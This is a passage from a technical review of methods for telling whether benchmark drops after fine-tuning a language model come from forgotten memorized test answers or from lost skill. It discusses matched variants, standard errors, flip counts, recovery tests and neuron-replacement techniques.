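If memory of the original helps with the variant, the calculation will count lost memorization as lost skill. Opoku and Banahene measured how large this error could be. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples each, including 100 GSM8K questions, and used 100 other GSM8K questions as a control. Relative to the control questions, accuracy rose by 25 points on the trained questions in their original wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. About 76% of the advantage carried over to the paraphrases, though the 95% interval runs from 50% to 113%.

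If forgetting works the same way in reverse, a model that loses 8 points of memorized advantage on the original test would lose about 6 on a paraphrased one. $D$ would be only 2, and the researcher would report 6 points of lost skill when the model had lost none. Changing the numbers in the problems should reduce this error, though partly memorized solutions could still raise the model's score, as they may have done for Kocyigit and Yildirim's GRPO-trained models on GSMPlus.

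The problem can be even worse with multiple-choice tests. In another experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained StableLM-2-1.6B on 100 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, together with the text of the correct options. Accuracy rose by 49 points on the original questions and by 51 when they reworded the questions but kept the options, so comparing the two versions would not have exposed the memorization. When they reworded the options as well, the gain was about 20 points, averaged over four training runs.

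Fine-tuning can also change how much harder the variant is. On ARC questions that StableLM hadn't trained on, accuracy rose by 5 points on the originals and fell by 1 on the fully reworded versions. This gives a $D$ of about −6, from which a researcher might have concluded that the model had started to recall memorized answers, although it hadn't. With 100 questions or fewer in each group, chance could explain most of this difference. Giving a clean model the same fine-tuning would help show whether the fine-tuning changes how much harder the variant is.

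### An example with 1,000 items per test

To estimate how precise a drop is, the researcher needs to know which items flipped between right and wrong after fine-tuning, because the size of the drop doesn't show this. Suppose the original and the variant have 1,000 items each, and no item on one is derived from an item on the other.

| Test | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop in points | Standard error |
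|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 40 | 8.0 | 1.24 |
| Variant | 70 | 50 | 2.0 | 1.09 |

The standard error is the typical amount by which the result would vary with a different random selection of questions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, give the variance of such a drop, from which the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{b + c}{N} - \left(\frac{b - c}{N}\right)^2\right]}$$

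where $N$ is the number of items, $b$ is the number of right-to-wrong flips and $c$ is the number of wrong-to-right flips. Many researchers instead calculate an error for each score and combine the two as if the models had answered different questions. For a fall from 80% to 72%, that gives 1.90 points instead of 1.24. Kübler and colleagues calculate that the usual method overstates the error about 2.2 times when accuracy is near 50% and a tenth of the items flip, so it can hide a real loss.

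The two tests have different questions, so their errors combine as

$$SE_D = \sqrt{1.24^2 + 1.09^2} \approx 1.65$$

The estimate of lost memorization is 6.0 points, with a 95% interval from about 2.8 to 9.2. If the assumptions hold, the model almost certainly lost some memorized answers.

The evidence about skill is weaker. The 95% interval for the variant's 2-point drop runs from −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the model may have lost no skill, or lost skill may account for half of the drop on the original. Kübler and colleagues recommend testing only the items that flipped. If the model had lost no skill, each flip on the variant would be equally likely to go either way, and at least 70 of the 120 flips would go from right to wrong about 4% of the time. This result is borderline evidence that the model lost some skill. A researcher who reports that "the variant showed no significant drop" should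 add that the results are also consistent with a 4-point loss.

Smaller effects are easy to miss. Xiao and Cheng define the smallest reliably detectable effect as 2.8 standard errors, which a study would detect 80% of the time. Here that is 4.6 points for lost memorization and 3.1 for lost skill. Both are larger than many published drops. Measuring the variant's drop to within 1 point would take about 4,600 items.

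It is better to report the losses in points than as percentages of the drop. Memorization accounts for 6 of the 8 points, or 75%, but that percentage is very uncertain because it comes from dividing one uncertain number by another. In one of Opoku and Banahene's models, for example, the share of the memorized advantage that carried over to paraphrases was 73%, with an interval from 19% to 168%.

If the researcher made each variant item from an original item, the estimate stays at 6.0 but its error changes. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the change on the variant item from the change on the original and then calculates the standard error of these differences. In terms of the correlation $r$ between the changes on paired items,

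$$SE_D = \sqrt{1.24^2 + 1.09^2 - 2r(1.24)(1.09)}$$

Items that flip on the original will often flip on the variant too, which makes $r$ positive. If $r$ is 0.3, the error falls to about 1.39 and the interval narrows to between 3.3 and 8.7. Pairing doesn't make the estimate of lost skill more precise, because that estimate comes from the variant alone. If each original has several variants, the researcher should average their results before calculating the error, because variants of the same problem are not independent.

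### Points or odds

Subtracting one drop from the other is valid only if a given loss of skill lowers both scores by the same number of points. This is doubtful when the scores are far apart, such as when the original falls from 95% to 90% and the variant from 70% to 60%.

In percentage points, the score on the variant fell twice as much, so $D$ is −5 and inflation appears to have grown. The alternative is to compare log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of right answers. On this scale, a drop from 95% to 90% is larger than one from 70% to 60%, because the share of wrong answers doubles.

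| Test | Before | After | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 90% | 5 | 0.75 |
| Variant | 70% | 60% | 10 | 0.44 |

Now the original lost more, which suggests that the model did lose memorized answers. The conclusion has reversed although the scores are the same.

Neither scale is always right, because the answer depends on how recall and skill combine. Suppose the model gets an item right if it either recalls the answer or can solve the problem, and is no more likely to recall the answers to problems it can solve. If $R$ is the share of answers it recalls, then

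$$O = R + (1 - R)V \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = \frac{O - V}{1 - V}$$

This gives 83% before fine-tuning and 75% after. Memorization added 25 points to the score before fine-tuning and 30 after, even though the model had forgotten some answers. Recalled answers raise the score only on problems the model can't solve by skill, and there were more of those after fine-tuning.

The same formula shows that $D$ can be negative even if the model's memory doesn't change. Suppose a model recalls 30% of the answers both before and after fine-tuning, and its skill falls from 70% to 60%. Its score on the original falls 7 points, from 79% to 72%, while its score on the variant falls 10 points. The original score falls less because the loss of skill doesn't affect the answers the model recalls.

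In the 1,000-item example, where the score falls from 80% to 72% on the original and from 70% to 68% on the variant, all these calculations support the same conclusion. The log-odds fall by 0.44 on the original and 0.09 on the variant, and the share of answers recalled falls from 33% to 13%. When the scales lead to different conclusions, the researcher should report both results rather than choose the more convenient one. This is less likely to happen when the variant's scores are close to the original's.

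### What flip counts add

A small drop can hide many changes in individual answers. Harmon and colleagues argue that this matters for knowledge, because remembering one president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They therefore count answers that go from right to wrong as forgetting, and separately count those that go from wrong to right as "backward transfer", meaning improvement on earlier material.

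On a multiple-choice test, some flips come from guessing. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among $k$ options. Wrong guesses should then be $k - 1$ times as common as lucky ones, so a model with accuracy $a$ gets $(1 - a)/(k - 1)$ of the items right by luck. They multiply this share before fine-tuning by the error rate after it, and subtract the result from the share of items that flipped from right to wrong, $F$:

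$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{(1 - a_0)(1 - a_1)}{k - 1},\ 0\right)$$

In the paper's example, accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%. The paper puts raw forgetting at 10% and chance-adjusted forgetting at "only about 6%", but the formula subtracts $0.2 \times 0.3 / 3$, or 2%, which leaves 8%. The raw figure is also a minimum, since it assumes that no item flipped from wrong to right.

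The formula probably subtracts too little. By its own assumptions, a model that scores 80% on four-option questions knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses on the other 26.7%. If it retook the test with new guesses, 5% of all items would flip from right to wrong by chance. The formula would subtract only 1.3%, so an unchanged model would appear to have forgotten 3.7% of the items. This shortfall arises because the formula uses the error rate for the whole test, which is 20% here, while guesses among four options are wrong 75% of the time. Real models often repeat the same guess, so the shortfall may be smaller in practice.

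The adjustment also can't detect lost memorization. It divides right answers into lucky guesses and "true knowledge", so a memorized answer counts as knowledge. If each question in the 1,000-item example had four options, chance-adjusted forgetting would be 10.1% on the original test and 3.8% on the variant. Someone with only the original would conclude that the model had forgotten the answers to about a tenth of the test, but couldn't tell how many of those answers it had merely memorized.

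Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. Some of the overall results are below, as percentages of items after adjusting for chance.

| Training | Resulting model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
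| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| Reasoning training on a small dataset | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning training on a large dataset | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Reasoning training on a large code dataset | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
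| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | INTELLECT-2 32B | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Most of these models forgot less than earlier studies of fine-tuning on one task after another would suggest, and larger models usually forgot less than smaller ones. Instruction tuning helped most with mathematics, where the 7B model lost 4.2% of items and gained 19.0%. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results of reasoning training on large datasets, though narrow training data seemed to do more damage. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after training didn't reliably reduce forgetting.

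They report especially heavy forgetting in the "culture" category, reaching 25.3% in an instruction-tuned Llama model. But this category contains only two tasks, understanding sports and recommending movies, so the result is weak evidence that fine-tuning erases cultural knowledge.

Counting flips is useful for the code model because it lost 7.6% of items and gained 6.2%, so subtracting one accuracy score from the other would show only a 1.4-point drop. But flips in both directions can also be noise. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct twice with the same settings, always taking the likeliest token, and 1.3% of items still flipped because of rounding errors. Changing the software or hardware raised this to as much as 2.8%. A compressed version of the model flipped 8.7% of items with no loss of accuracy. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, which adds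 more randomness. They suspect that INTELLECT-2 barely differs from the model it started from, so its 1.3% may be close to the noise level for a strong model. Running each starting model twice and counting the flips would measure this noise directly.

### Comparing with a model trained on something else

A matched variant helps to show what the model lost. A matched training control shows how much of the loss came from the content of the fine-tuning data and how much any similar training would have caused. The researcher trains a second copy of the base model with the same settings and number of steps, on data that differ only in the feature under study. To measure an alignment tax, for example, the control data could be ordinary requests and answers of the same length as the safety examples.

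In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used such a control to study the effects of false training data. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on documents that named Madrid as the capital of Spain, and another on matching documents that named Beijing. They ran both copies and the base model on all 14,042 questions in the MMLU test set.

| Model | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
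| Base | 77.35% |
| After training on true documents | 73.28% |
| After training on false documents | 72.97% |

The total drop splits into a part shared with the control and a part specific to the false documents:

$$S_0 - S_{\text{false}} = (S_0 - S_{\text{true}}) + (S_{\text{true}} - S_{\text{false}})$$

The score fell 4.39 points after training on false documents and 4.07 points after training on true ones. The remaining 0.31 points have a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.86, so the difference could easily be zero. Without the true-document control, a reader might have blamed the false documents for the whole drop. Exactly one of the two trained models was right on 1,492 questions, but these differences nearly cancelled out, with the model trained on true documents right on 768 and the one trained on false documents right on 724.

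The control doesn't show what caused the shared 4.07-point drop. Tian and Rizoiu consider it consistent with forgetting, but it could reflect lost skill, lost memorized MMLU answers or a change in how the model handles the test format. When each question came with five solved examples, the base model scored only 72.07%, the model trained on true documents 73.24%, and the one trained on false documents 72.08%. Neither trained model scored below the base model in that format, and the gap between the two trained models grew to 1.16 points. Also testing all three models on a matched variant of MMLU would show whether the shared loss included memorized answers.

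Tian and Rizoiu also repeated the training with new random seeds, which determine the random choices made during training. The three models trained on true documents scored between 61.1% and 73.3%, and in one pair the model trained on false documents scored 10.4 points higher. The interval above accounts for variation in the choice of questions but not between training runs, so it is far too narrow to predict the result of another run. The standard errors in the 1,000-item example have the same limitation. Opoku and Banahene's estimates for a single model varied by up to 16 points over four runs. Researchers with the resources should fine-tune several times and treat each run, rather than each question, as one observation.

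A clean twin lets us control for the test items too. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) continued the pretraining of a 160-million-parameter model on text with 200 planted questions from SQuAD, and gave a twin the same training without them. It measured the gap between planted and held-back questions in each model, then subtracted the clean model's gap from the contaminated model's, using five pairs of training runs. The subtraction removes any difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions. Nobody has a clean twin of a commercial base model, and when Xiao and Cheng used other clean models instead, the result was stable only if the clean and contaminated models were similar in ability.

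### Choosing items by the base model's results

Studying only the items that the base model answered correctly can produce a large drop even if the model hasn't changed. This selection seems sensible because a model can only forget answers it once got right.

Suppose a model always solves 600 of 1,000 problems and solves each of the other 400 half the time. It will get about 800 right, 200 of them by luck. If the same model tries those 800 again, it will solve the 600 and about 100 of the other 200, so its score on them will fall from 100% to about 87.5% without any training. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of partly lucky results to be worse the next time.

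Subtracting the variant's drop doesn't remove the error. If each problem had an equally hard variant, the model would score about 87.5% on the variants of the selected problems both times, because nobody selected the variants by their results. The score on the originals would appear to drop by 12.5 points while the score on the variants stayed the same, which is the pattern lost memorization would produce.

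The simplest solution is to use every item. If the researcher needs a subset, they can select items using one run of the base model and take the starting score from a second, independent run. Selecting items by whether the base model recited them in a continuation test is also safer, as long as the researcher ignores whether it answered them correctly in the main evaluation.

Kübler and colleagues suggest another way to save computation, which is to leave out questions whose results don't change between repeated runs. When they ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the result never changed on 5,604 of 12,032 questions. They propose dropping these because they rarely flip when a developer compresses a model. In a study of memorization, this could remove the questions needed to measure lost memorization, because a base model is likely to answer a strongly memorized question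 correctly every time.

### Reading the two tests together

The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern, assuming the changes are larger than the uncertainty and the variant is well matched.

| Original | Variant | Likeliest explanation | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Lost memorization | A skill loss too small for the variant to detect |
| Falls | Falls less | Lost memorization and lost skill | Lost memorization alone, if memory of the original also helped on the variant |
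| Falls | Falls equally | Lost skill | Answers in a form that the grader rejects on both tests |
| Falls | Falls more | Lost skill, with recalled answers protecting the original score | New trouble with the variant's format |
| Falls | Rises | Lost memorization and improved skill | Loss of misleading memories that had lowered the variant score |
| Steady | Falls | Lost skill, hidden by protected or returning memorized answers | New trouble with the variant's format |
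| Steady | Rises | Improved skill, offset by lost memorization | The model got used to the variant's format |
| Rises | Steady | Returning memorized answers | Test items in the fine-tuning data |
| Rises | Rises equally | Improved skill | Better answer formatting on both tests |

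## Checking whether the skill is still there but no longer shown

A similar drop on the original test and the matched variant usually means the model has lost skill, but the grader may instead be marking right answers wrong because of their format. Fine-tuning can also make a model stop using a skill it still has, and a better prompt or a little training would bring it back.

### Reading the failed answers and changing the settings

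The easiest check is to read the answers the grader marked wrong. When Harmon and colleagues did this, they found that a model trained on code might answer a question about the US president and then carry on writing code, which made the answer hard to extract. Adding solved examples to the prompt helped. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct sometimes wrote random text in several languages.

Harmon and colleagues warn that, for the code models that answered with numbers or inside Python programs, the measured forgetting depends heavily on how answers are extracted. Nobody knows how much of the 17.7% forgetting in Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B would remain with a better parser (the program that finds the final answer in a response).

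If the right option is "B: 12" and the model writes "12", a parser that looks only for a letter will mark the answer wrong. A parser that accepts 12 anywhere in the response will mark it right, but will also give credit to a model that mentions 12 in its working and then chooses another option. The researcher should use the same parser for both checkpoints and read a sample of the answers that the two parsers grade differently.

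In the earlier example with 1,000 items per test, 70 variant items flipped from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, a drop of 2 points. If 30 of the 70 items that failed only after fine-tuning had the right answer in the wrong form, and so did 10 of the 50 that failed only before it, the form of the answers accounts for 20 items, which is the whole drop. The researcher should also read some items that failed both times. If the model gave the right answer in the wrong form before fine-tuning and a wrong answer afterwards, it lost skill that the flip counts don't include.

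Other settings can also lower a score without any loss of skill.

| Setting | What can go wrong after fine-tuning | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's) | The model expects a template that the test doesn't use, or the reverse | Run both checkpoints with and without it |
| Number of solved examples | The model no longer follows the format from instructions alone | Use none, then a few |
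| Token limit | The model reasons for longer and runs out of room before answering | Raise the limit and count unfinished answers |
| Refusals | The model declines a harmless question, which counts as wrong | Count refusals separately, and compare the checkpoints on questions that both answered |

Changing a setting can also remove a drop by making the base model worse, as adding five solved examples did in Tian and Rizoiu's MMLU experiment. Researchers should therefore report both scores, not just the difference. They should also try the same settings on both checkpoints. Trying ten prompts on the fine-tuned model and keeping the best result would raise its score by luck alone. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the settings on half of the items and reporting the scores on the other half.

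### Spurious forgetting

Sometimes the answers really are wrong, but the model still has the knowledge it needs to get them right. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call this spurious forgetting. They split performance into two parts:

$$\text{task performance} = \text{task alignment} + \text{underlying knowledge}$$

Task alignment is the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of task, and has nothing to do with safety. The plus sign isn't literal. A model that knew every answer but had no task alignment would score about zero, so multiplying knowledge by task alignment would describe the score better than adding them.

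To separate the two parts, Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They pretrained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them and fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

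They then took copies of the model from many points in training, fine-tuned each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end scored 96%. Without this retraining, the final model scored 11%. The retraining questions didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must still have known those answers. About 85 points of the drop therefore came from knowledge the model still had but no longer showed, and about 4 may have been real loss.

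Most of the damage seems to come from changes in the layers closest to the input. When Zheng and colleagues froze those layers during the last stage, final accuracy on old questions rose from 11% to 44%. Mixing in 20% of the old data worked better, raising accuracy to 77%.

The example from safety training is less convincing. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to make it completely obedient lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the score back to about 99%. But the test consists of harmful requests, so a model that had only learned to refuse everything would also do well. The experiment with invented people doesn't have this problem, because a model can't do well by guessing their birthdays.

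However, that experiment involved only memorized facts. It is strong evidence that memorized answers can survive a collapse in accuracy, but much weaker evidence about skills such as solving new math problems.

### How new facts can hide old ones

Two studies from late 2026 examine why knowledge survives. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) found that old facts can come back even while the model trains only on new ones. Recall of the old facts collapses, partly recovers and then slowly declines for good.

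They explain this with a very small network that stores each fact as a key (what the question is about) and a value (the answer). The key of fact $i$ is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is a direction that all keys share, $e_i$ is a direction specific to that fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. The network turns each key into a hidden state, a list of numbers from which it reads the answer. During training on new facts, the hidden state $h_a$ of an old fact changes at a rate of approximately

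$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move together. If the new answers come from one part of the vocabulary, this shift makes the network favour that part whatever the question. The differences between the old facts, which identify their answers, barely change.

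The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. As the shared shift grows, the part specific to each fact therefore shrinks. This helps at first, because the specific parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, weakening their specific parts hurts performance, so training reduces the shift and the old facts become readable again. Meanwhile, small changes to the representations of individual facts build up and cause the lasting decline.

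Palit and colleagues tested this explanation in a small Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on invented biographies. When they subtracted the average change from the model's output scores for the old facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, and tracked facts it already knew. One set of new facts assigned random employers, cities and languages to invented people, and another listed the manufacturers of real products. Recall of the old facts fell with both sets but recovered only with the invented people. They suggest that a product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training never removes it. The two sets also differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

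In both cases, Palit and colleagues could restore most of the hidden facts by editing the model. They removed the single largest direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each parameter matrix in the main layers. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This edit could become a useful recovery test for open-weight models because it needs no training data, but so far they have tried it on only one pretrained model, and only on recall of facts.

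### Fast suppression and slow loss

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied rules instead of facts. They trained Transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. In the main experiment, they kept three of the six ways to expand each symbol. The share of the model's output that used the deleted rules quickly fell from about half to nearly zero. But when a deleted rule appeared in the input, the model could still interpret it and predict what came next. That ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps before it faded.

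The two losses responded differently to the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each training step. If every step pushes a parameter in the same direction, it moves a distance proportional to $\eta t$ after $t$ steps. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel and it moves a distance proportional to $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore

$$t_{\text{steady}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta} \qquad t_{\text{random}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

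Halving the learning rate doubled the time before the deleted rules disappeared from the output and quadrupled the time before the model lost the ability to interpret them. Luo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning suppresses the behaviour directly, while accumulated noise slowly destroys what supports it.

They found a similar separation in an 8-layer model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after about that point. The model recovered its French immediately if French text returned to the training data before then, but relearned it much less readily afterwards. The pattern appeared only in some cases in larger models (Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters), and those experiments concerned code formatting.

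Both studies suggest that a short fine-tuning run with a low learning rate is more likely to hide an ability than to erase it. This should apply to memorized test answers as well as skill, but neither study used benchmark questions or multi-step mathematics. The studies also give a good reason to test several checkpoints during fine-tuning, since a single score could come from the lowest point of a temporary collapse.

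### Testing for recovery

A researcher can test for hidden skill with increasingly strong interventions, starting with a clearer prompt, then a few solved examples in the prompt, then a short retraining on related problems. The first two don't change the model's parameters, so if they restore the score on the variant, the skill was still there. Retraining is harder to interpret because it can teach the model something new. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining on questions about invented people, since questions about one person teach nothing about another. The problem remains for a skill like algebra, because practice on some problems improves performance on others.

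Retraining can also bring back memorized test answers, as Kocyigit and Yildirim found with planted test items. The researcher should therefore measure recovery on the matched variant as well as the original, and remove both versions' test items and their semantic duplicates from the retraining data. Practice problems from a different source are safer, because even a benchmark's own training set can be too close to its test set. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that reinforcement learning on benchmarks' training sets gave nearly the same scores as training directly on the test sets.

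The base model needs the same retraining, to show how much the practice helps a model that has lost nothing. These are invented scores.

| Model | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 80 | 70 |
| Fine-tuned | 70 | 60 |
| Base, after retraining | 81 | 72 |
| Fine-tuned, after retraining | 79 | 64 |

Retraining shrank the gap between the two models from 10 points to 2 on the original test, but only from 10 to 8 on the variant. Most of the recovery on the original test therefore probably came from the model recalling memorized answers again. Hidden skill that the model still has but doesn't show can't explain most of the loss.

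A failed recovery test doesn't prove that the skill is gone, since a better prompt or different practice problems might have worked. A researcher can say that particular attempts didn't reverse the loss, and should describe those attempts.

### Training every model on the task before comparing them

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) turns retraining into a general method for comparing models by giving every model the same task training before the test. This is meant to remove the advantage some models have because their developers included question-and-answer data in pretraining. Such data gives a model practice at the kind of task in a benchmark without showing it any test items.

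Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model for three passes on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU, or 600,000 math problems for GSM8K, and both gaps shrank to about half a point. As a check, they fine-tuned only some of the older models on the task, which produced gaps between those models and the rest of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning both groups removed these gaps too.

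This could also explain high scores that might otherwise be attributed to memorization. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers scored each option by how probable the model considered its text. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorizing the questions would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have been better at the multiple-choice format. Scoring options by probability is also a useful check on a drop after fine-tuning, because it needs no parser.

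To apply the method to a drop, the researcher trains the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same task data and compares them again. This can equalize how familiar they are with the format and how they tend to answer. How much else it equalizes depends on the data. According to Wang and Heckel, whose alternative method appears below, the MMLU training questions are mostly reading comprehension. They consider this a drawback, but it helps here because such questions teach the format without teaching most of the facts that MMLU tests. The 600,000 mathematics problems, however, could repair a real loss of skill. If the gap closes after training on them, the researcher knows that the loss is reversible but not that the skill was there all along.

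Task training doesn't reliably even out the effect of memorized answers between the two models, since it can overwrite them in one and revive them in the other. It can also lower scores. Accuracy fell in several of the 56 models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, and they had to use a learning rate ten times lower for those models.

The choice of training data also matters. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. They propose reinforcement learning instead. The model first trains with GRPO on a single question with a known answer, to learn the format. It then trains on the benchmark's questions without their answers.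 It writes 32 responses to each question, and those that match the most common final answer earn a reward.

Wang and Heckel used this to test whether earlier fine-tuning had improved models' reasoning. The reported scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B versions fine-tuned for reasoning averaged 27 points above the base model's. After all the models received the new training, the gap nearly disappeared, although models trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

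Some of the gap may have closed because the earlier scores came from other papers with their own test settings. In a similar comparison with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the base model's MATH-500 score rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while the fine-tuned version's fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. The base model's rise accounts for most of the narrowing, but the fine-tuned version's fall could reflect different settings, such as Wang and Heckel's limit of 3,072 tokens per answer.

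Training on the test questions is a bigger problem if the base model has memorized them, as Qwen2.5 models have done with much of MATH-500. When the memorized answer is the most common one, training reinforces it. Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half. This is good evidence against overfitting during the new training, but the base model could have memorized both halves in pretraining. For a contaminated base model, training on one half of a matched variant and testing on the other would be better.

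The method also doesn't suit code, because two correct programs can look completely different. Without the single labelled example, it can fail badly, as when one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses on a medical benchmark.

### Changes in behaviour that accuracy misses

Fine-tuning may change how a model answers even if its accuracy stays the same. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measures such changes with tests built from 28 existing benchmarks. The tests separate what a model can do with an ideal prompt, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. The researchers fine-tuned seven models with up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data, mixed with general data.

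An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data improved by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on a test of instruction-following, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. These are relative changes, so a fall from 50 to 45 points counts as a 10% drop.

SFT on legal data changed default behaviour much more. Averaged over model sizes, Gemma models became 54.9% less likely to attempt tasks with missing information and 39.3% less verbose. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may be harmless or even desirable, but the changes can also lower scores on other tests. Llama models used 13.6% fewer reasoning steps, which could make them worse at mathematics until someone prompts them to show more working.

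Llama models also became 9.2% less likely to give answers in a required format that a program could read. If unreadable answers count as wrong but would otherwise have been right as often as the rest, a score of 80 would fall to about 72.6 with no loss of skill. A researcher who sees a drop of that size should first check what share of the answers were readable.

CapTrack doesn't fully separate ability from behaviour, because it measures much of what a model "can do" by ordinary benchmark accuracy. After SFT on legal data, Gemma models lost 11.3% in the category for knowledge and skills, mainly on mathematics and code. That category includes GSM8K, HumanEval and MBPP, so some of the loss could come from forgetting memorized test answers.

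Some losses also shrank with further training. Thede and colleagues followed SFT with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The Llama models' loss in instruction-following fell from 13.5% after SFT to 1.7% after DPO. Many developers use both stages, so a model tested between them can show a loss that the finished model doesn't have.

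## Weakening memorization on purpose, and skills that depend on memory

Some researchers keep the original test, rather than replacing it with a matched variant, and weaken the model's recall while it answers. If this worked perfectly, the remaining score would measure skill, and nobody would have to write new questions. To be useful, a method should lower a contaminated model's score to that of an otherwise identical model that never trained on the test, without lowering scores on tests the model hasn't memorized.

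### Replacing shortcut neurons

Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, try to find the neurons in a model that produce memorized answers. A neuron is a single unit of the model, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. The method has four steps.

1. Fine-tune one copy of a base model on data that include test questions, and another on data that don't.
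2. Run both copies on the test questions and look for neurons whose activations differ most.
3. Replace the activations of a group of neurons with the base model's, and measure how accuracy changes in each copy. The group's score is

$$C = (a_{\text{con}} - a'_{\text{con}}) + 1 - (a_{\text{un}} - a'_{\text{un}})$$

where $a$ is accuracy before the replacement, $a'$ is accuracy after it, and the subscripts stand for the contaminated and uncontaminated copies. A group that costs the contaminated copy 5 points and the other copy 1 point scores 1.04.

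4. Take the 5,000 best neurons, about 1.4% of those in LLaMA2-7B. Each time the model under test writes a token, run the base model on the same text and copy over its activations for those neurons.

These are the results for LLaMA2-7B on half of the GSM8K test. The base model scored 18.5%.

| Added to the fine-tuning data | Normal score | Score with neurons replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Only general instructions | 20.2 | 21.5 |
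| GSM8K practice problems | 35.0 | 28.5 |
| The test questions, once | 40.5 | 27.0 |
| The test questions, five times | 80.0 | 30.2 |

The method removed most of the inflation, but it also lowered the score of the model trained only on practice problems by 6.5 points. Zhu, Tu and colleagues attribute this drop to familiarity with the benchmark's format. Some of the lost points could reflect real skill, since that model also beat the base model on a different set of mathematics problems.

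They report little harm on other tests, with changes of less than 2 points on MMLU. But when Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) tried the method on three newer models in *When Benchmarks Leak*, the models lost between 5.7 and 25.6 points on clean tests. Chai and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned this one less carefully, but losses that large would obscure most of the drops a researcher might want to explain.

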